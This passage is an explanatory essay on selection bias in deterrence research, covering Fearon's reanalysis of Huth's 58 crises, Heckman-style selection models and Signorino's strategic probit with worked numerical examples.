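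Huth had used six measures of interest, three for the defender and three for the challenger, and none had an effect on deterrence success that he could reliably distinguish from zero. Fearon took the three defender measures (alliance with the protégé, trade with it and arms transfers to it) and added contiguity, meaning that the defender and protégé shared a border or had only a short stretch of water between them. He then checked whether each measure predicted that the defender would fight in the 24 crises where deterrence had failed. A measure's correlation with fighting in those crises should have the opposite sign from its correlation with deterrence success across all 58 crises, so a measure that predicts fighting should be associated with failed deterrence.

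| Defender's tie to the protégé | Correlation with the defender's decision to fight (N = 24) | Correlation with deterrence success (N = 58) | Fits the selection argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | .17 | −.12 | Yes |
| Contiguity | .44 | −.17 | Yes |
| Trade | .45 | .02 | No |
| Arms transfers | −.20 | .14 | Yes |

The signs reverse for three of the four measures. Arms transfers fit because they are associated with defenders that don't fight, which is odd for a sign of commitment. Fearon suggests that governments may send arms as an easier substitute for fighting when they are reluctant to fight. His examples are Portugal, which did not fight India for Goa in 1961, and the Soviet Union, which did not fight China for Vietnam in 1979. This explanation is plausible, but he offers it after seeing the result.

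The correlations are weak evidence either way. With 24 cases, a correlation must be larger than about .40 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations for contiguity and trade are, but those for alliances and arms transfers aren't. With 58 cases the threshold is about .26, and none of the four correlations reaches it, so the data don't firmly establish both halves of the reversal for any measure. The 24 crises are also a selected group, since they include only cases in which the challenger pressed on after the defender's threat.

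Fearon also ran a logit model, a regression for outcomes with only two possible values, to control for other factors such as the military balance and the defender's conduct. In this model, threats on behalf of allies are significantly less likely to succeed (coefficient −7.27, standard error 3.33). The estimate for contiguity is again negative but too uncertain to rely on (−2.11, standard error 1.75). However, the model estimates nine effects from only 24 failures and 34 successes. Taken literally, the coefficient for alliances means that an alliance divides the odds of success by more than 1,000. The estimate is probably this extreme largely because the sample is small, even if its sign is right.

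The model also makes the trade result harder to dismiss. The coefficient on trade is positive and significant (0.98, with a standard error of 0.45), so threats work more often when the defender trades heavily with the protégé. In 54 cases, Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work* (1984) had also found that success was associated with close economic and political ties. The two studies share many cases, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it makes the anomaly less likely to come from Fearon's choice of variables.

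Fearon says that if the trade result isn't an accident, it suggests that challengers systematically misjudge defenders. Trade ties predict that a defender will fight, but challengers don't seem to account for this. He doubts that his data could reveal such a mistake, since measures like trade and alliances are very crude compared with what leaders know about each case. His doubt is reasonable, but the crudeness of the data is also a reason to be cautious about the three measures that fit his theory.

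Evidence of commitment that emerged during the crisis was associated with success, as Fearon expected. Defenders did better when they matched the challenger's military moves and when their diplomacy was firm but flexible. The traditional view predicts this too. Fearon also claims that the timing of the evidence matters, which depends mostly on the negative result for alliances.

### What earlier crises revealed

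Huth had also concluded that a defender's past conduct affects whether its threats work. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had bullied the same challenger, or given in to it, in their last crisis. Fearon pointed out that Huth's estimates compared each kind of past conduct with cases in which the two states had no previous crisis. Fearon compared the kinds of conduct with each other and found that differences as large as those in the data would arise by chance about one time in three. So the data don't show that it matters whether the defender was tough or conciliatory last time.

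Deterrence does seem more likely to fail when there has been any previous crisis with the challenger, as Fearon predicted. He reports that it failed in 18 of 40 cases with a previous crisis (45%) and in 2 of 18 cases without one (11%).

These counts can't all be right, because they add up to 20 failures and the dataset has 24. If the missing four all belonged to the cases without a previous crisis, the failure rates would be 33% and 45%, a much smaller difference. A separate logit model supports Fearon's conclusion, but its coefficient for a previous crisis (−1.91, with a standard error of 0.97) is barely significant at the 5% level. States that have clashed before may have unusually intractable disputes, and their threats could fail for that reason even if challengers did not select themselves in the way Fearon describes.

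### Newer data

Vesna Danilovic addresses both the coding dispute and the selection problem in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001). The article introduces a new dataset of extended immediate deterrence from 1895 to 1985, with refined criteria for what counts as a threat. It also treats compromise as a separate outcome between success and failure, which better fits crises such as Munich.

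Danilovic found that more powerful states were less likely to give in, as expected if there were selection effects. Alliances also predicted behaviour more reliably than earlier studies had assumed. But compromise was the only outcome strongly associated with the balance of power. This complicates the earlier findings about strong defenders, because Huth and Russett had to code every compromise as either a success or a failure. Part of the apparent effect of power on winning could therefore depend on how they classified compromises.

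Other researchers have changed the method or enlarged the sample. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, turned Huth and Russett's reasoning into a game and used the game as their statistical model. Earlier, Huth, Gelpi and Bennett had tested deterrence theory on 97 encounters between great powers from 1816 to 1984 and found considerable support for it. Their sample is larger, but cases enter it by the same rule. *Escalation of Great Power Disputes*, in the ICPSR data archive, defines an encounter as a threat or military build-up by one great power followed by a counterthreat from another. More encounters of this kind let researchers estimate more precisely what happens after a defender resists, but the data still omit challengers who expected resistance and stayed away.

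## Can a standard statistical correction remove the bias?

Fearon dealt with selection by working out which correlations it should reverse and then checking their signs. Many researchers use a more general tool, a selection model, which has one equation for whether a case enters the sample and another for the outcome, and allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. The model removes the bias under certain conditions, but studies of conflict rarely meet them, and a researcher with records only of breakdowns cannot.

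### When "valid for this sample" is not enough

An unrepresentative sample does not always bias an estimate. Suppose that *Y* = *Xb* + *e*, where *Y* is the outcome, *X* is an explanatory variable, the slope *b* is the effect of *X*, and the error *e* is the combined effect of everything the researcher has not measured. Suppose also that *e* averages zero at every value of *X*. A researcher who studies only disputes with high values of *X*, such as those over valuable territory, will still estimate *b* correctly on average, because *e* still averages zero in those disputes.

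A result from one set of disputes may not extend to others if the true relationship isn't a straight line. *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino 2002) gives the example of a V-shaped relationship, where a researcher who saw only one arm would get the direction of the other wrong. But the findings are still correct for the disputes studied, so the researcher can limit the claim to those disputes.

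Signorino complains that researchers use the same phrase when selection is related to the outcome, where it offers no protection. Suppose that *Y* measures how violent a dispute becomes, and that archives hold only disputes with *Y* above 0. The average outcome in the archives is then

E[*Y* | *X*, *Y* > 0] = *Xb* + E[*e* | *e* > −*Xb*].

The last term is no longer zero. A dispute with a low *Xb* gets into the archives only if something unmeasured, such as a reckless commander, made it unusually violent, while one with a high *Xb* gets in almost regardless. The average error among archived disputes therefore falls as *Xb* rises, which hides part of the effect of *X*. The table shows how much, assuming *e* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

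| *Xb* | Share of disputes in the archives | Their average error | Their average *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.06 | 2.06 |

Each step down the table should raise *Y* by 1. In the archives, *Y* rises by only 0.27, 0.49 and 0.77, so the estimated slope shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks most where the most disputes are missing. The flatter line describes the archived disputes accurately, but it misstates the effect of *Xb* even in them, because raising *Xb* by 1 in any one of those disputes would still have raised *Y* by 1.

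### Heckman's correction

In this derivation, a single error determines both whether a dispute enters the sample and how it turns out. More often, entry and outcome have separate errors, as when a challenger decides whether to attack and the defender then decides whether to resist. Ignoring selection then biases the estimated slopes if the two errors are correlated and the variables that predict entry are related to those that predict the outcome. If the errors are correlated but the variables are unrelated, only the estimated constant is biased, as Leemann (2012) notes in *Strategy and Sample Selection*.

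The economist James Heckman showed in the 1970s that this bias is equivalent to leaving a variable out of the regression, and that researchers can estimate the missing variable. Sweeney explains the three-step procedure in *Implementing and Interpreting Sample Selection Models*.

1. The researcher takes all potential cases, including those that never entered the sample, and fits a probit model of entry. This adds up the factors that predict entry, each with its own weight, and converts the total score *s* into a probability using the normal distribution.
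2. For each case that entered, the researcher calculates λ = φ(*s*)/Φ(*s*), where φ is the height of the normal curve at *s* and Φ is the area to its left. This is the average entry error among cases with that score. A case with a 16% chance of entering has a λ of 1.53, as in the table above.
3. The researcher regresses the outcome on its explanatory variables and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates how far the two errors vary together.

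An example with invented numbers shows the bias that the correction is meant to remove. Suppose that challengers threaten 50% of the states that have no ally and 16% of those that have one. The average entry error among these challengers is then 0.80 for states without allies and 1.53 for states with them. Suppose also that the outcome is how hard the challenger presses on after meeting resistance, and that the error in this outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the entry error. The challengers of allied states will then press harder by an average of 0.5 × (1.53 − 0.80), or about 0.36, for reasons the researcher hasn't measured. If an alliance in fact reduces the pressure by 0.2, it will appear to increase the pressure by 0.16. Fearon predicted this kind of reversal for alliances.

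The first step requires information about cases that stayed out of the sample, which a dataset of only wars or failed negotiations lacks. If the question is what makes breakdown more likely, the outcome is also the same in every case, so the second equation has no variation to explain.

### What the correlation stands for

Most outcomes in conflict research are yes-or-no, such as whether a dispute became a war. The usual selection model for these outcomes has two probit equations with correlated errors, estimated together. If *s*₁ is the score for entry, *s*₂ the score for war and ρ the correlation between the errors, the probabilities are as follows.

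| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| No dispute | Φ(−*s*₁) |
| Dispute without war | Φ₂(*s*₁, −*s*₂, −ρ) |
| Dispute and war | Φ₂(*s*₁, *s*₂, ρ) |

Here Φ₂ is the chance that two correlated normal variables both fall below the values given. A computer searches for the weights and the value of ρ that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If both scores are 0, half of all potential disputes begin. Half of those become wars if ρ is 0, but two thirds do if ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.5, a researcher who looked only at disputes would overestimate how prone to war the whole group was.

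A positive ρ means that parties who entered a dispute against the odds are also more likely to fight than their measured characteristics suggest. Unmeasured resolve would have this effect, but so would an unmeasured taste for fighting. Leemann lists three sources of error in models of strategic choice: factors that the researcher has failed to measure, mistakes by the parties, and private information. So even with a well-estimated correlation, a researcher can't tell whether resolve, private information or aggression caused the wars. The correlation also depends on what the researcher has measured, since a good indicator of resolve would move its effect out of the errors and into the scores.

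### Why entry needs a variable of its own

In the alliance example, the third step of Heckman's correction fails if alliances are the only variable. Every allied state has a λ of 1.53 and every other state has a λ of 0.80, so the regression cannot separate the effect of λ from the effect of the alliance. The researcher needs a variable that affects entry but does not directly affect the outcome.

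Suppose a letting agency reminds half of its landlords, chosen at random, to review their rents. The reminder leads more landlords to ask for an increase but doesn't affect what they do if the tenant refuses. If disputes begun without a reminder end more often with the tenant leaving, the landlords who needed no prompting were probably more determined. The researcher can therefore learn about ρ from the difference between the two groups.

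Such variables are hard to find in international crises. A potential challenger considers its chances in a war, its stakes and its costs before making a threat, and again when it meets resistance. Anything that makes a threat more attractive is therefore likely to also affect whether the challenger presses on.

A researcher can still fit the model with the same variables in both equations, because λ is a curve and the rest of the outcome equation is a straight line. But λ is nearly straight too. As the chance of entry rises from 2% to 50%, in equal steps of the score, λ falls from 2.37 to 1.94, 1.53, 1.14 and 0.80. The estimate therefore depends on a slight curve whose shape comes from the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. It is well known that, without a variable that affects only entry, the data cannot identify the effects in a classical selection model unless the researcher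 assumes a shape for the errors. Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, instead calculate bounds on the values that the effect could take. Reporting a range seems more honest when no suitable variable exists, though a wide one may not show whether a factor makes war more or less likely.

Sartori (2003), in *An Estimator for Some Binary-Outcome Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions*, designed an estimator for yes-or-no outcomes in which the same factors affect both decisions. She notes that this situation arises naturally in game-theoretic models. She warns against adding a variable to the entry equation without a theoretical reason, in the mistaken belief that this will help. Instead, she assumes that the unmeasured influences on the two decisions are the same, so ρ is 1 and the researcher doesn't have to estimate it.

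This assumption is reasonable if one party makes both decisions and both depend on one lasting quality, such as its resolve. The party then makes a threat if its resolve exceeds one threshold and fights if it exceeds another. The assumption is less plausible if the party learns something important between the two decisions, as the German chancellor did when Russia mobilised in 1914. It is even less plausible if the challenger controls entry and the defender controls the outcome. The assumption would also be hard to check with the same data, because without a variable that affects only entry, the data contain little information about ρ.

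A dispute about treaties shows how much can depend on these choices. Von Stein used a selection estimator and attributed much of the apparent effect of treaties to screening, meaning that the states that sign would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* objects to the estimator's strong distributional assumptions. Its reanalysis first matches similar cases to reduce dependence on the model, and finds effects close to those in the study von Stein disputed. On this account, the two sides' results differed mainly because of their models rather than selection bias.

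### Conflict onset and escalation together

A well-known application to war is Reed's *A Unified Statistical Model of Conflict Onset and Escalation* (2000). It estimates two equations together, one for whether a pair of states enters a conflict and one for whether the conflict escalates. Modeling them separately would mean assuming that states enter conflict for reasons unrelated to escalation. Political scientists usually cite Reed for the finding that shared democracy helps keep pairs of states out of conflict but has a much less clear effect on escalation after accounting for selection. A separate model of escalation could easily get this effect wrong, because two democracies that end up in a dispute are an unusual pair, and whatever unmeasured grievance brought them there may also drive them to fight.

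Results like this warrant caution. Brandt and Schneider (2007), in *Selection Models and the Study of Politics*, argue that many political scientists use nearly the same predictors in both equations and can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even about whether selection is present. They illustrate the problem by replicating Reed's analysis, and advise against using these models in some cases. Results also depend on how researchers define escalation. *Unpacking escalation* (2011) compares several measures and finds few relationships that hold across them, although territorial disputes have a consistent influence.

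Signorino raises a more basic objection to treating a dyad as a single decision-maker. One state makes a threat and the other decides how to respond, so the pair doesn't choose together to enter a conflict. Nobody has proved that the combined behaviour of two states playing a game against each other looks like a single decision that depends on a weighted sum of factors.

The cases in the first equation have also been selected. Dyads may exchange hostile statements before a military dispute begins, and some never reach a dispute. Kinsella and Russett, in *Conflict Emergence and Escalation in Interactive International Dyads*, include this earlier stage in their study of 1951 to 1992. *A unified model of war onset and outcome* (2003) instead adds a later stage, using the two-probit approach to link the start of a war to who wins it. But earlier choices also determined which states became hostile,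 and the same problem arises at whatever stage a model starts.

Signorino accepts that this regress has no end, but he argues that statistical analysis is still possible because the bias depends on how strongly the errors at different stages are correlated. He suggests that people look only a few moves ahead, so the errors may be correlated across just a few decisions. This argument applies less well to resolve, because a state that cares deeply about a piece of territory may care for decades, and this could influence every choice from the first hostile statement to the war.

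### A biased sample of what?

Heckman's correction was designed for questions such as what people who stayed at home would have earned if they had migrated. It makes sense to treat that wage as missing, but it is less clear that peace is a missing value. Vance and Ritter (2014), in *Is Peace a Missing Value or a Zero?*, argue that for many political questions it is better to treat peace as a real outcome with a value of zero. They recommend a two-part model, which estimates whether conflict occurs and then how severe it is, without estimating how severe it would have been in peaceful cases. Using data on past wars, they show that the choice of model can change the conclusions.

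Fearon makes a related objection to calling immediate deterrence a biased sample. He thinks the idea of a single population of deterrence encounters came from classical deterrence theory, which covers the decision to attack but leaves out the threats and counterthreats that come first. Once a researcher includes these, general and immediate deterrence become two decisions in one process. An alliance can discourage threats and still be associated with deterrence failure once a threat has been made, and neither relationship is a biased estimate of the other.

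This is a strong argument against calculating a single corrected success rate for deterrence. It is a weaker argument against selection models, since a researcher can use one equation for each decision without assuming a common population. The correction is also still useful for estimating how a given challenger would respond to a more credible threat. Fearon agrees that this is a different question from how credibility and success are related across crises.

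However, the standard model leaves out the main link between the two decisions. The challenger decides whether to make a threat partly by predicting what the defender will do, but the usual entry equation just adds up factors with fixed weights. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, a challenger got 1 if the defender gave in and *w* if there was a war. When the chance of resistance rises from 50% to 80%, the expected value of a challenge falls from 0.3 to −0.12 for a challenger with *w* = −0.4, which therefore stays out. For a challenger with *w* = 0.8, it falls only from 0.9 to 0.84, so a single weight on the chance of resistance cannot be right for both.

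Allowing the errors to be correlated doesn't fix this, because the equation combines factors the researcher has already measured in the wrong way. Signorino and Tarar report that fitting an ordinary logit model to strategic choices has the same effect as omitting a variable. In Signorino's simulations, ignoring anticipation generally did more damage than ignoring the correlation. A researcher could let the effect of resistance vary with the challenger's value for war, but would need a model of the challenger's decision to know how it should vary.

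## How does a statistical model built from the game itself work?

A strategic probit replaces the weighted sum in the entry equation with the attacker's expected payoff. The researcher writes down who moves when and what each outcome is worth to each side, works out how likely each choice is if the attacker looks ahead, and fits those probabilities to the recorded outcomes.

### From a two-move game to a likelihood

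Signorino's 2002 article uses the simplest possible game. An attacker either attacks or leaves the status quo alone. If it attacks, the defender either resists, which means war, or capitulates. Let *S*, *C* and *W* be the attacker's payoffs from the status quo, capitulation and war. The defender's resolve, *d*, is how much more it values war than capitulation. Each decision also includes a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. As before, Φ converts a score into a probability.

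The researcher works backwards from the last move:

1. The defender resists if *d* plus its error is above zero, so P(resist) = Φ(*d*).
2. The attacker can't see the defender's error, but it knows how likely resistance is. Attacking is therefore worth EU = [1 − P(resist)] × *C* + P(resist) × *W* on average.
3. The attacker attacks if EU plus its own error is above *S*, so P(attack) = Φ(EU − *S*).

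If the two errors are independent, multiplying the chances along each path gives the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Status quo | 1 − P(attack) |
| Capitulation | P(attack) × [1 − P(resist)] |
| War | P(attack) × P(resist) |

In real data the researcher does not know the payoffs, and instead writes each one as a weighted sum of measured factors. For example, *d* might be a constant plus one weight times the defender's trade with the threatened state and another times the balance of forces. A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable, by maximising

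ln *L* = Σ [*s* ln P(status quo) + *c* ln P(capitulation) + *w* ln P(war)].

The sum covers all disputes, and *s*, *c* and *w* each equal 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. The weighted sums are the same as in an ordinary probit, but the defender's weights now also affect the attacker's choice, because they determine how much resistance the attacker expects.

### A worked example

Suppose the attacker gets 0 from the status quo, 1 from capitulation and −1 from war. The table shows what happens as the defender's net value for resisting rises.

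| Defender's net value for resisting (*d*) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender resists if attacked | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Attacker's expected payoff from attacking | 0.68 | 0 | −0.68 |
| Attack | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Capitulation | 63% | 25% | 4% |
| War | 12% | 25% | 21% |

More resolve always makes the defender more likely to resist and the attacker less likely to attack. War requires both an attack and resistance, so its probability first rises and then falls as resolve increases. At *d* = −1, wars are rare because the defender usually gives in. As *d* rises from 0 to 1, the probability of an attack falls faster than the probability of resistance rises. The probability of war peaks at about 25%, when *d* is about 0.2, and then falls towards 16%, which is the share of attackers whose errors are large enough to make them attack even when war is certain.

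The same chance of war can therefore come from very different disputes. It is 21% both when *d* is 1 and when *d* is about −0.45. In the first case, a quarter of defenders are attacked and most of those fight, while in the second, nearly two thirds are attacked and only a third of those fight. A researcher who knew only how often war broke out could not distinguish a defender that deters most attackers from one that usually gives in.

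The likelihood separates such cases because it uses all three outcomes. Suppose that, of 100 disputes between similar parties, 50 end with the status quo intact, 25 in capitulation and 25 in war. With the attacker's payoffs as above, ln *L* is about −104 if *d* is 0 and about −134 if *d* is −1 or 1, so a *d* of 0 fits much better.

### What an ordinary probit would find

Many studies of conflict record only whether there was a war. Suppose a researcher has equal numbers of disputes at each of the three levels of resolve and fits an ordinary probit of war on *d*. The fitted chances of war rise from about 15% to 19% to 24%, so the researcher would conclude that war is more likely when the defender is more resolved. This is wrong when resolve goes from 0 to 1, where the true chance falls from 25% to 21%.

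The conclusion also depends on which defenders are in the data. If *d* takes the values −2, −1 and 0, the true chances of war are 2%, 12% and 25%, and resolve appears to make war much more likely. If *d* takes the values 0, 1 and 2, the chances are 25%, 21% and 17%, and resolve appears to make war less likely. Two researchers could therefore report opposite effects even though the parties in both datasets were playing the same game for the same stakes. Neither could discover the turning point with an ordinary probit, because it assumes that a factor always moves the probability of war in the same direction.

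In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (1999), Signorino simulated data from a known strategic process and showed that conclusions from logit regressions could be far from the truth, and sometimes its exact opposite. Signorino and Yilmaz, in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, describe the 1999 article as more a warning than a full analysis, since it did not establish when the resulting errors would be mild or severe.

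### Where the randomness comes from

Without errors, each choice in the game would be certain, and a single dispute that went the other way would refute the model. The errors can come from the three sources that Leemann lists. Signorino (2003), in *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models*, sets out what the parties know in each case:

- **Errors in choice.** The parties misjudge each other's payoffs or make mistakes in carrying out their decisions. The other side knows that such mistakes happen and allows for them.
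- **Private payoffs.** Each party knows exactly what it wants, but the other party and the researcher know only the average and how much it varies.
- **Factors the researcher misses.** The parties know everything about each other, and only the researcher is uncertain.

He shows that in strategic models the three sources generally lead to different probabilities, so assuming the wrong one biases the estimates. The worked example shows how much this can matter. All three versions in the table have the same payoffs, with the errors scaled so that the defender resists equally often in each.

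| Source of the errors | Attack when *d* is −1, 0, 1 | War when *d* is −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in choice | 75%, 50%, 25% | 12%, 25%, 21% |
| Private payoffs | 77%, 50%, 23% | 12%, 25%, 19% |
| Factors the researcher misses | 73%, 50%, 27% | 3%, 8%, 13% |

The attack rates are almost the same, but the last version has far fewer wars, and the number of wars keeps rising with resolve. If an attacker in this version knows that the defender will resist, it attacks only if it prefers war to the status quo, so every war results from aggression. With private payoffs, some attackers end up at war because they gambled that the defender would give in.

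A researcher who chooses a source of error partly decides in advance whether private information can explain any of the wars. In this example, the researcher could tell from the war rates which version was right, because the payoffs are known. If the researcher also had to estimate the payoffs, a different set of payoffs might remove much of the difference in war rates between the versions.

### When an ordinary model gets the attacker wrong

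A researcher might avoid the problem with war data by studying the attacker's decision separately. This would work in the worked example because attacks fall steadily as resolve rises. Signorino and Yilmaz show that it can fail when attackers differ in what they want.

A small increase in the defender's resolve moves some probability from capitulation to war, so it changes the value of attacking in proportion to *W* − *C*, the attacker's payoff from war minus its payoff from capitulation. The increase discourages attackers that prefer capitulation and encourages any that prefer war. An ordinary logit or probit summarises these effects in one coefficient, which Signorino and Yilmaz show is approximately proportional to the average *W* minus the average *C*. If the two averages are equal, the researcher will find that resolve has no effect on attacks, even though every attacker takes it into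 account. More data won't help, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

They checked this with 2,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 disputes each. They drew *C*, *W* and the defender's value for war independently from the range −2 to 2, and gave each a true weight of 1. The strategic model recovered weights of about 1. The logit's average coefficients were 0.49 for each of the attacker's payoffs and 0.000 for the defender's resolve. When they widened the range of the payoffs to −10 to 10, the logit's estimated chance of attack was sometimes wrong by more than 40 percentage points.

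The design makes the logit look worse than it probably would in real disputes. Because *C* and *W* come from the same range, half of the simulated attackers would rather fight than have the defender give in. Few real attackers are likely to have that preference, since capitulation gives them what they want without the fighting. If nearly all prefer capitulation, the average *C* exceeds the average *W*, and the logit's negative coefficient on resolve correctly indicates that resolve deters attacks. In that case the negative sign is wrong only for the attackers that prefer war to capitulation, so Signorino and Yilmaz seem to go too far in saying that the logit would show the opposite of the true effect.

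The problem with war data arises even without such unusual preferences. In the worked example, every attacker values capitulation above war on average, yet the chance of war rises and then falls.

### Is anticipation or correlation more important?

The strategic probit assumes that the two sides' errors are independent, a weakness that the two-equation selection model was designed to avoid. The errors may be correlated. For example, if a province has religious importance that the researcher hasn't measured, both states may be unusually willing to fight over it.

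In his 2002 article, Signorino built a model in which the attacker anticipates the defender and the errors can be correlated. The correlation complicates the attacker's calculation, because the attacker can now learn something about the defender from its own private information. An attacker that is unusually attached to the province should expect the defender to be attached to it too. The researcher can't observe the attacker's error, so for every dispute and every set of weights the computer tries, the researcher has to solve numerically for the error at which the attacker would be indifferent. In a test with a true correlation of 0.8, the model's average estimate over 350 simulated datasets was 0.80.

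He then generated data from this fuller model and fitted two simpler models to them: the usual selection model, which allows for correlation but ignores anticipation, and the strategic probit with independent errors. He tried correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and set the variance of each measured payoff at between one tenth and ten times that of the errors. He generated 500 datasets of 2,000 disputes for each of the 15 combinations. To compare the models, he measured how far their predicted probabilities for the three outcomes were from the true ones, averaged over 125,000 combinations of payoffs.

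The selection model did clearly better only when the errors had ten times the variance of the measured payoffs. At three times the variance, the strategic probit was not much worse. At all the other ratios the strategic probit was closer to the truth, even with a correlation of 0.9. The selection model's worst results were also worse than the strategic probit's.

When the measured payoffs mattered more, the selection model also underestimated the correlation, and its estimates varied widely between datasets. This is a further reason not to treat the correlation as a sign of hidden resolve, as researchers sometimes do. The selection model still estimated the defender's weight correctly throughout, because the defender moves last and does not have to anticipate anyone else's move.

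Signorino acknowledges that he could be accused of favouring his own model by generating the data from a strategic game. He replies, fairly, that most theories of international conflict assume strategic behaviour. A more serious limitation is that his strategic probit always assumed the same game that generated the data. A researcher studying real disputes might leave out a move or give it to the wrong party, and these simulations don't show how much that would distort the estimates.

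### The 58 deterrence crises again

In *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar used the same two-move game and applied a strategic probit with private payoffs to Huth and Russett's 58 crises. The model correctly classified 93% of the outcomes and 96% of the attackers' decisions, compared with 84% of the attackers' decisions for Huth's earlier model.

This fit is less impressive than it sounds. The final model has 21 coefficients for 58 crises, and Signorino and Tarar arrived at it by dropping variables that were not statistically significant. They also used a significance threshold of 8%, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.

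Their most interesting result is that the same factor can make war more or less likely depending on the circumstances. The table shows the estimated effect of the defender having nuclear weapons in three hypothetical crises. Arms transfers and trade between the defender and protégé also increase somewhat from one row to the next.

| Forces of defender and protégé relative to attacker's | Chance of war without nuclear weapons | Chance of war with them | Chance of deterrence without them | Chance of deterrence with them |
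|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Three quarters | 96% | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| One and a quarter times | 24% | 0% | 76% | 100% |

In the weakest position, a defender without nuclear weapons almost always abandons the protégé. Nuclear weapons make the defender willing to fight but don't deter the attacker, so a crisis that would have ended in capitulation ends in war. In the stronger positions, the defender would probably have fought anyway, and the weapons mainly discourage the attack. The risk of war rises and falls in the same way in the worked example. The pattern is more believable than the numbers, since a jump from 2% to 99% is a very confident estimate to get from so few crises.

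Researchers can also use the model to ask what would have happened if one factor had been different. Signorino and Tarar illustrate this with two border crises between the Soviet Union and Japan over Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in north-east China. In 1937 Japan matched the number of Soviet troops at the border, and the Soviets withdrew. In 1938 Japan sent half as many troops as the Soviets, and the two sides fought. When Signorino and Tarar removed both crises from the data and estimated the model again, it still predicted both results, with a 97% chance of war in 1938. Predicting crises left out of the data is a better test than fit within the sample, but this test covers only two cases, which they picked as illustrations.

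Their claim about the Berlin blockade of 1948 is harder to accept. According to the model, the United States would almost certainly have surrendered Berlin without nuclear weapons. The calculation removes the weapons but keeps the rest of the crisis the same. But the Soviet Union might then have made different demands, or made them at a different time.

The model has this difficulty because it begins after the attacker has made a threat and the defender has answered. Signorino and Tarar acknowledge that selection may therefore still affect their results, and the estimates for alliances suggest that it does. An alliance makes the defender more willing to fight, as expected, but it also appears to make the attacker value war more. They suggest that the selection effect Fearon proposed explains this. If they are right, the coefficient reflects which attackers remained in the sample and does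 not show that alliances make war attractive.

Trade fits this explanation less well. It also makes the defender more willing to fight, but in their model this discourages attacks. Fearon found the same anomaly in these data, and a model of the last two moves cannot explain it. A model of the whole process would need data on situations where nobody made a threat. It would also need many more cases because it would have more outcomes to predict.

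### Could an ordinary model do the same job?

*In Defense of Comparative Statics* (Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn 2007) objects that researchers don't need a special estimator to test a strategic theory. They can work out from the game how each factor should affect the outcome, then test those predictions with a correctly specified ordinary logit or probit.

In the worked example, the researcher would know from the game that war should become more likely and then less likely as resolve rises. Adding the square of *d* to the ordinary probit would allow for this, and the new model would reproduce the chances of 12%, 25% and 21% exactly. It would therefore be good enough to test whether the predicted rise and fall occurs. But at *d* = 2 it would predict a chance of about 6%, while the true chance is 17%. The squared term can match the game within the range of the data, but it doesn't capture why the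 chance of war levels off.

Signorino replies that researchers seldom meet the condition. He and Yilmaz had already considered the suggestion that an ordinary model is adequate if the theory predicts effects in a consistent direction. They accept it only if the researcher shows that each factor's effect has the same direction whatever the values of all the others, and that is not true of the effects even in their two-move game.

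The number of extra terms also grows quickly. With six factors, an ordinary model has 7 coefficients. Adding all the squares and pairwise products brings the total to 28, and adding all the third-order terms brings it to 84. A dataset of 58 crises could not support that many. However, a researcher with a clear theory would need only a few of these terms, and Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn recommend using theory to choose them. Their approach seems adequate for testing whether a factor has the predicted effect. Estimating the parties' payoffs, or predicting their behaviour in new circumstances, requires a model built from the game, and the results are only as reliable as the game is.

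Bas, Signorino and Walker (2006), in *Statistical Backwards Induction*, offer a method that uses ordinary software but keeps the attacker's calculation. It estimates the last decision first:

1. The researcher fits an ordinary logit or probit to the choices of defenders that were attacked, and uses it to estimate the chance of resistance in every dispute, including those without an attack.
2. The researcher multiplies each factor in the attacker's payoff from war by the chance of resistance, and each factor in its payoff from capitulation by the chance of capitulation. An ordinary logit or probit of attack on these new variables then estimates the attacker's weights.

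In the worked example, the first step would put the chance of resistance at 16%, 50% and 84%, going from the least to the most resolved defender. Any factor that affects the attacker's value for war would then have about five times as much weight when the attacker faces the most resolved defender as when it faces the least resolved.

The method gives the right weights in large samples, and it can handle longer games where estimating everything at once is slow or fails. It also discards less data, because a dispute that is missing a fact about the attacker can still be used in the defender's equation. But the second step treats the estimated chances of resistance as if they were known, which makes the usual standard errors for the attacker's weights wrong. Bas and colleagues correct this by bootstrapping, or repeating the procedure on many random resamples of the data to see how much the estimates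 vary.

Both steps depend on the errors being independent. If attackers choose their targets partly by signs of weakness that the researcher hasn't measured, the defenders in the first step will be weaker than the data suggest. The researcher will underestimate how likely the other defenders were to resist, and will carry that mistake into the estimates of what the attackers wanted.

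## Can resolve and private information be recovered from observed choices?

Researchers use strategic models to estimate the parties' payoffs from records of disputes. These estimates are of little use if quite different payoffs would have produced the same records. In statistics, data identify a quantity if unlimited cases of the same kind would narrow it to a single value. Whether dispute records identify resolve depends largely on which outcomes they include. Private information is harder to recover because its amount can change without changing what anyone does.

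### What each kind of record adds

Suppose 100 similar disputes follow the two-move game behind the strategic probit, and 50 end with no attack, 25 in capitulation and 25 in war.

In all 25 wars, the attacker attacked and the defender resisted. That is true of any war, whatever the parties' payoffs, so a researcher who has only these cases cannot tell a reckless attacker from a cautious one. Adding the capitulations shows that defenders resisted half the time, which puts their net value for resisting at 0. The researcher still learns nothing about the attackers, since all 50 attacked.

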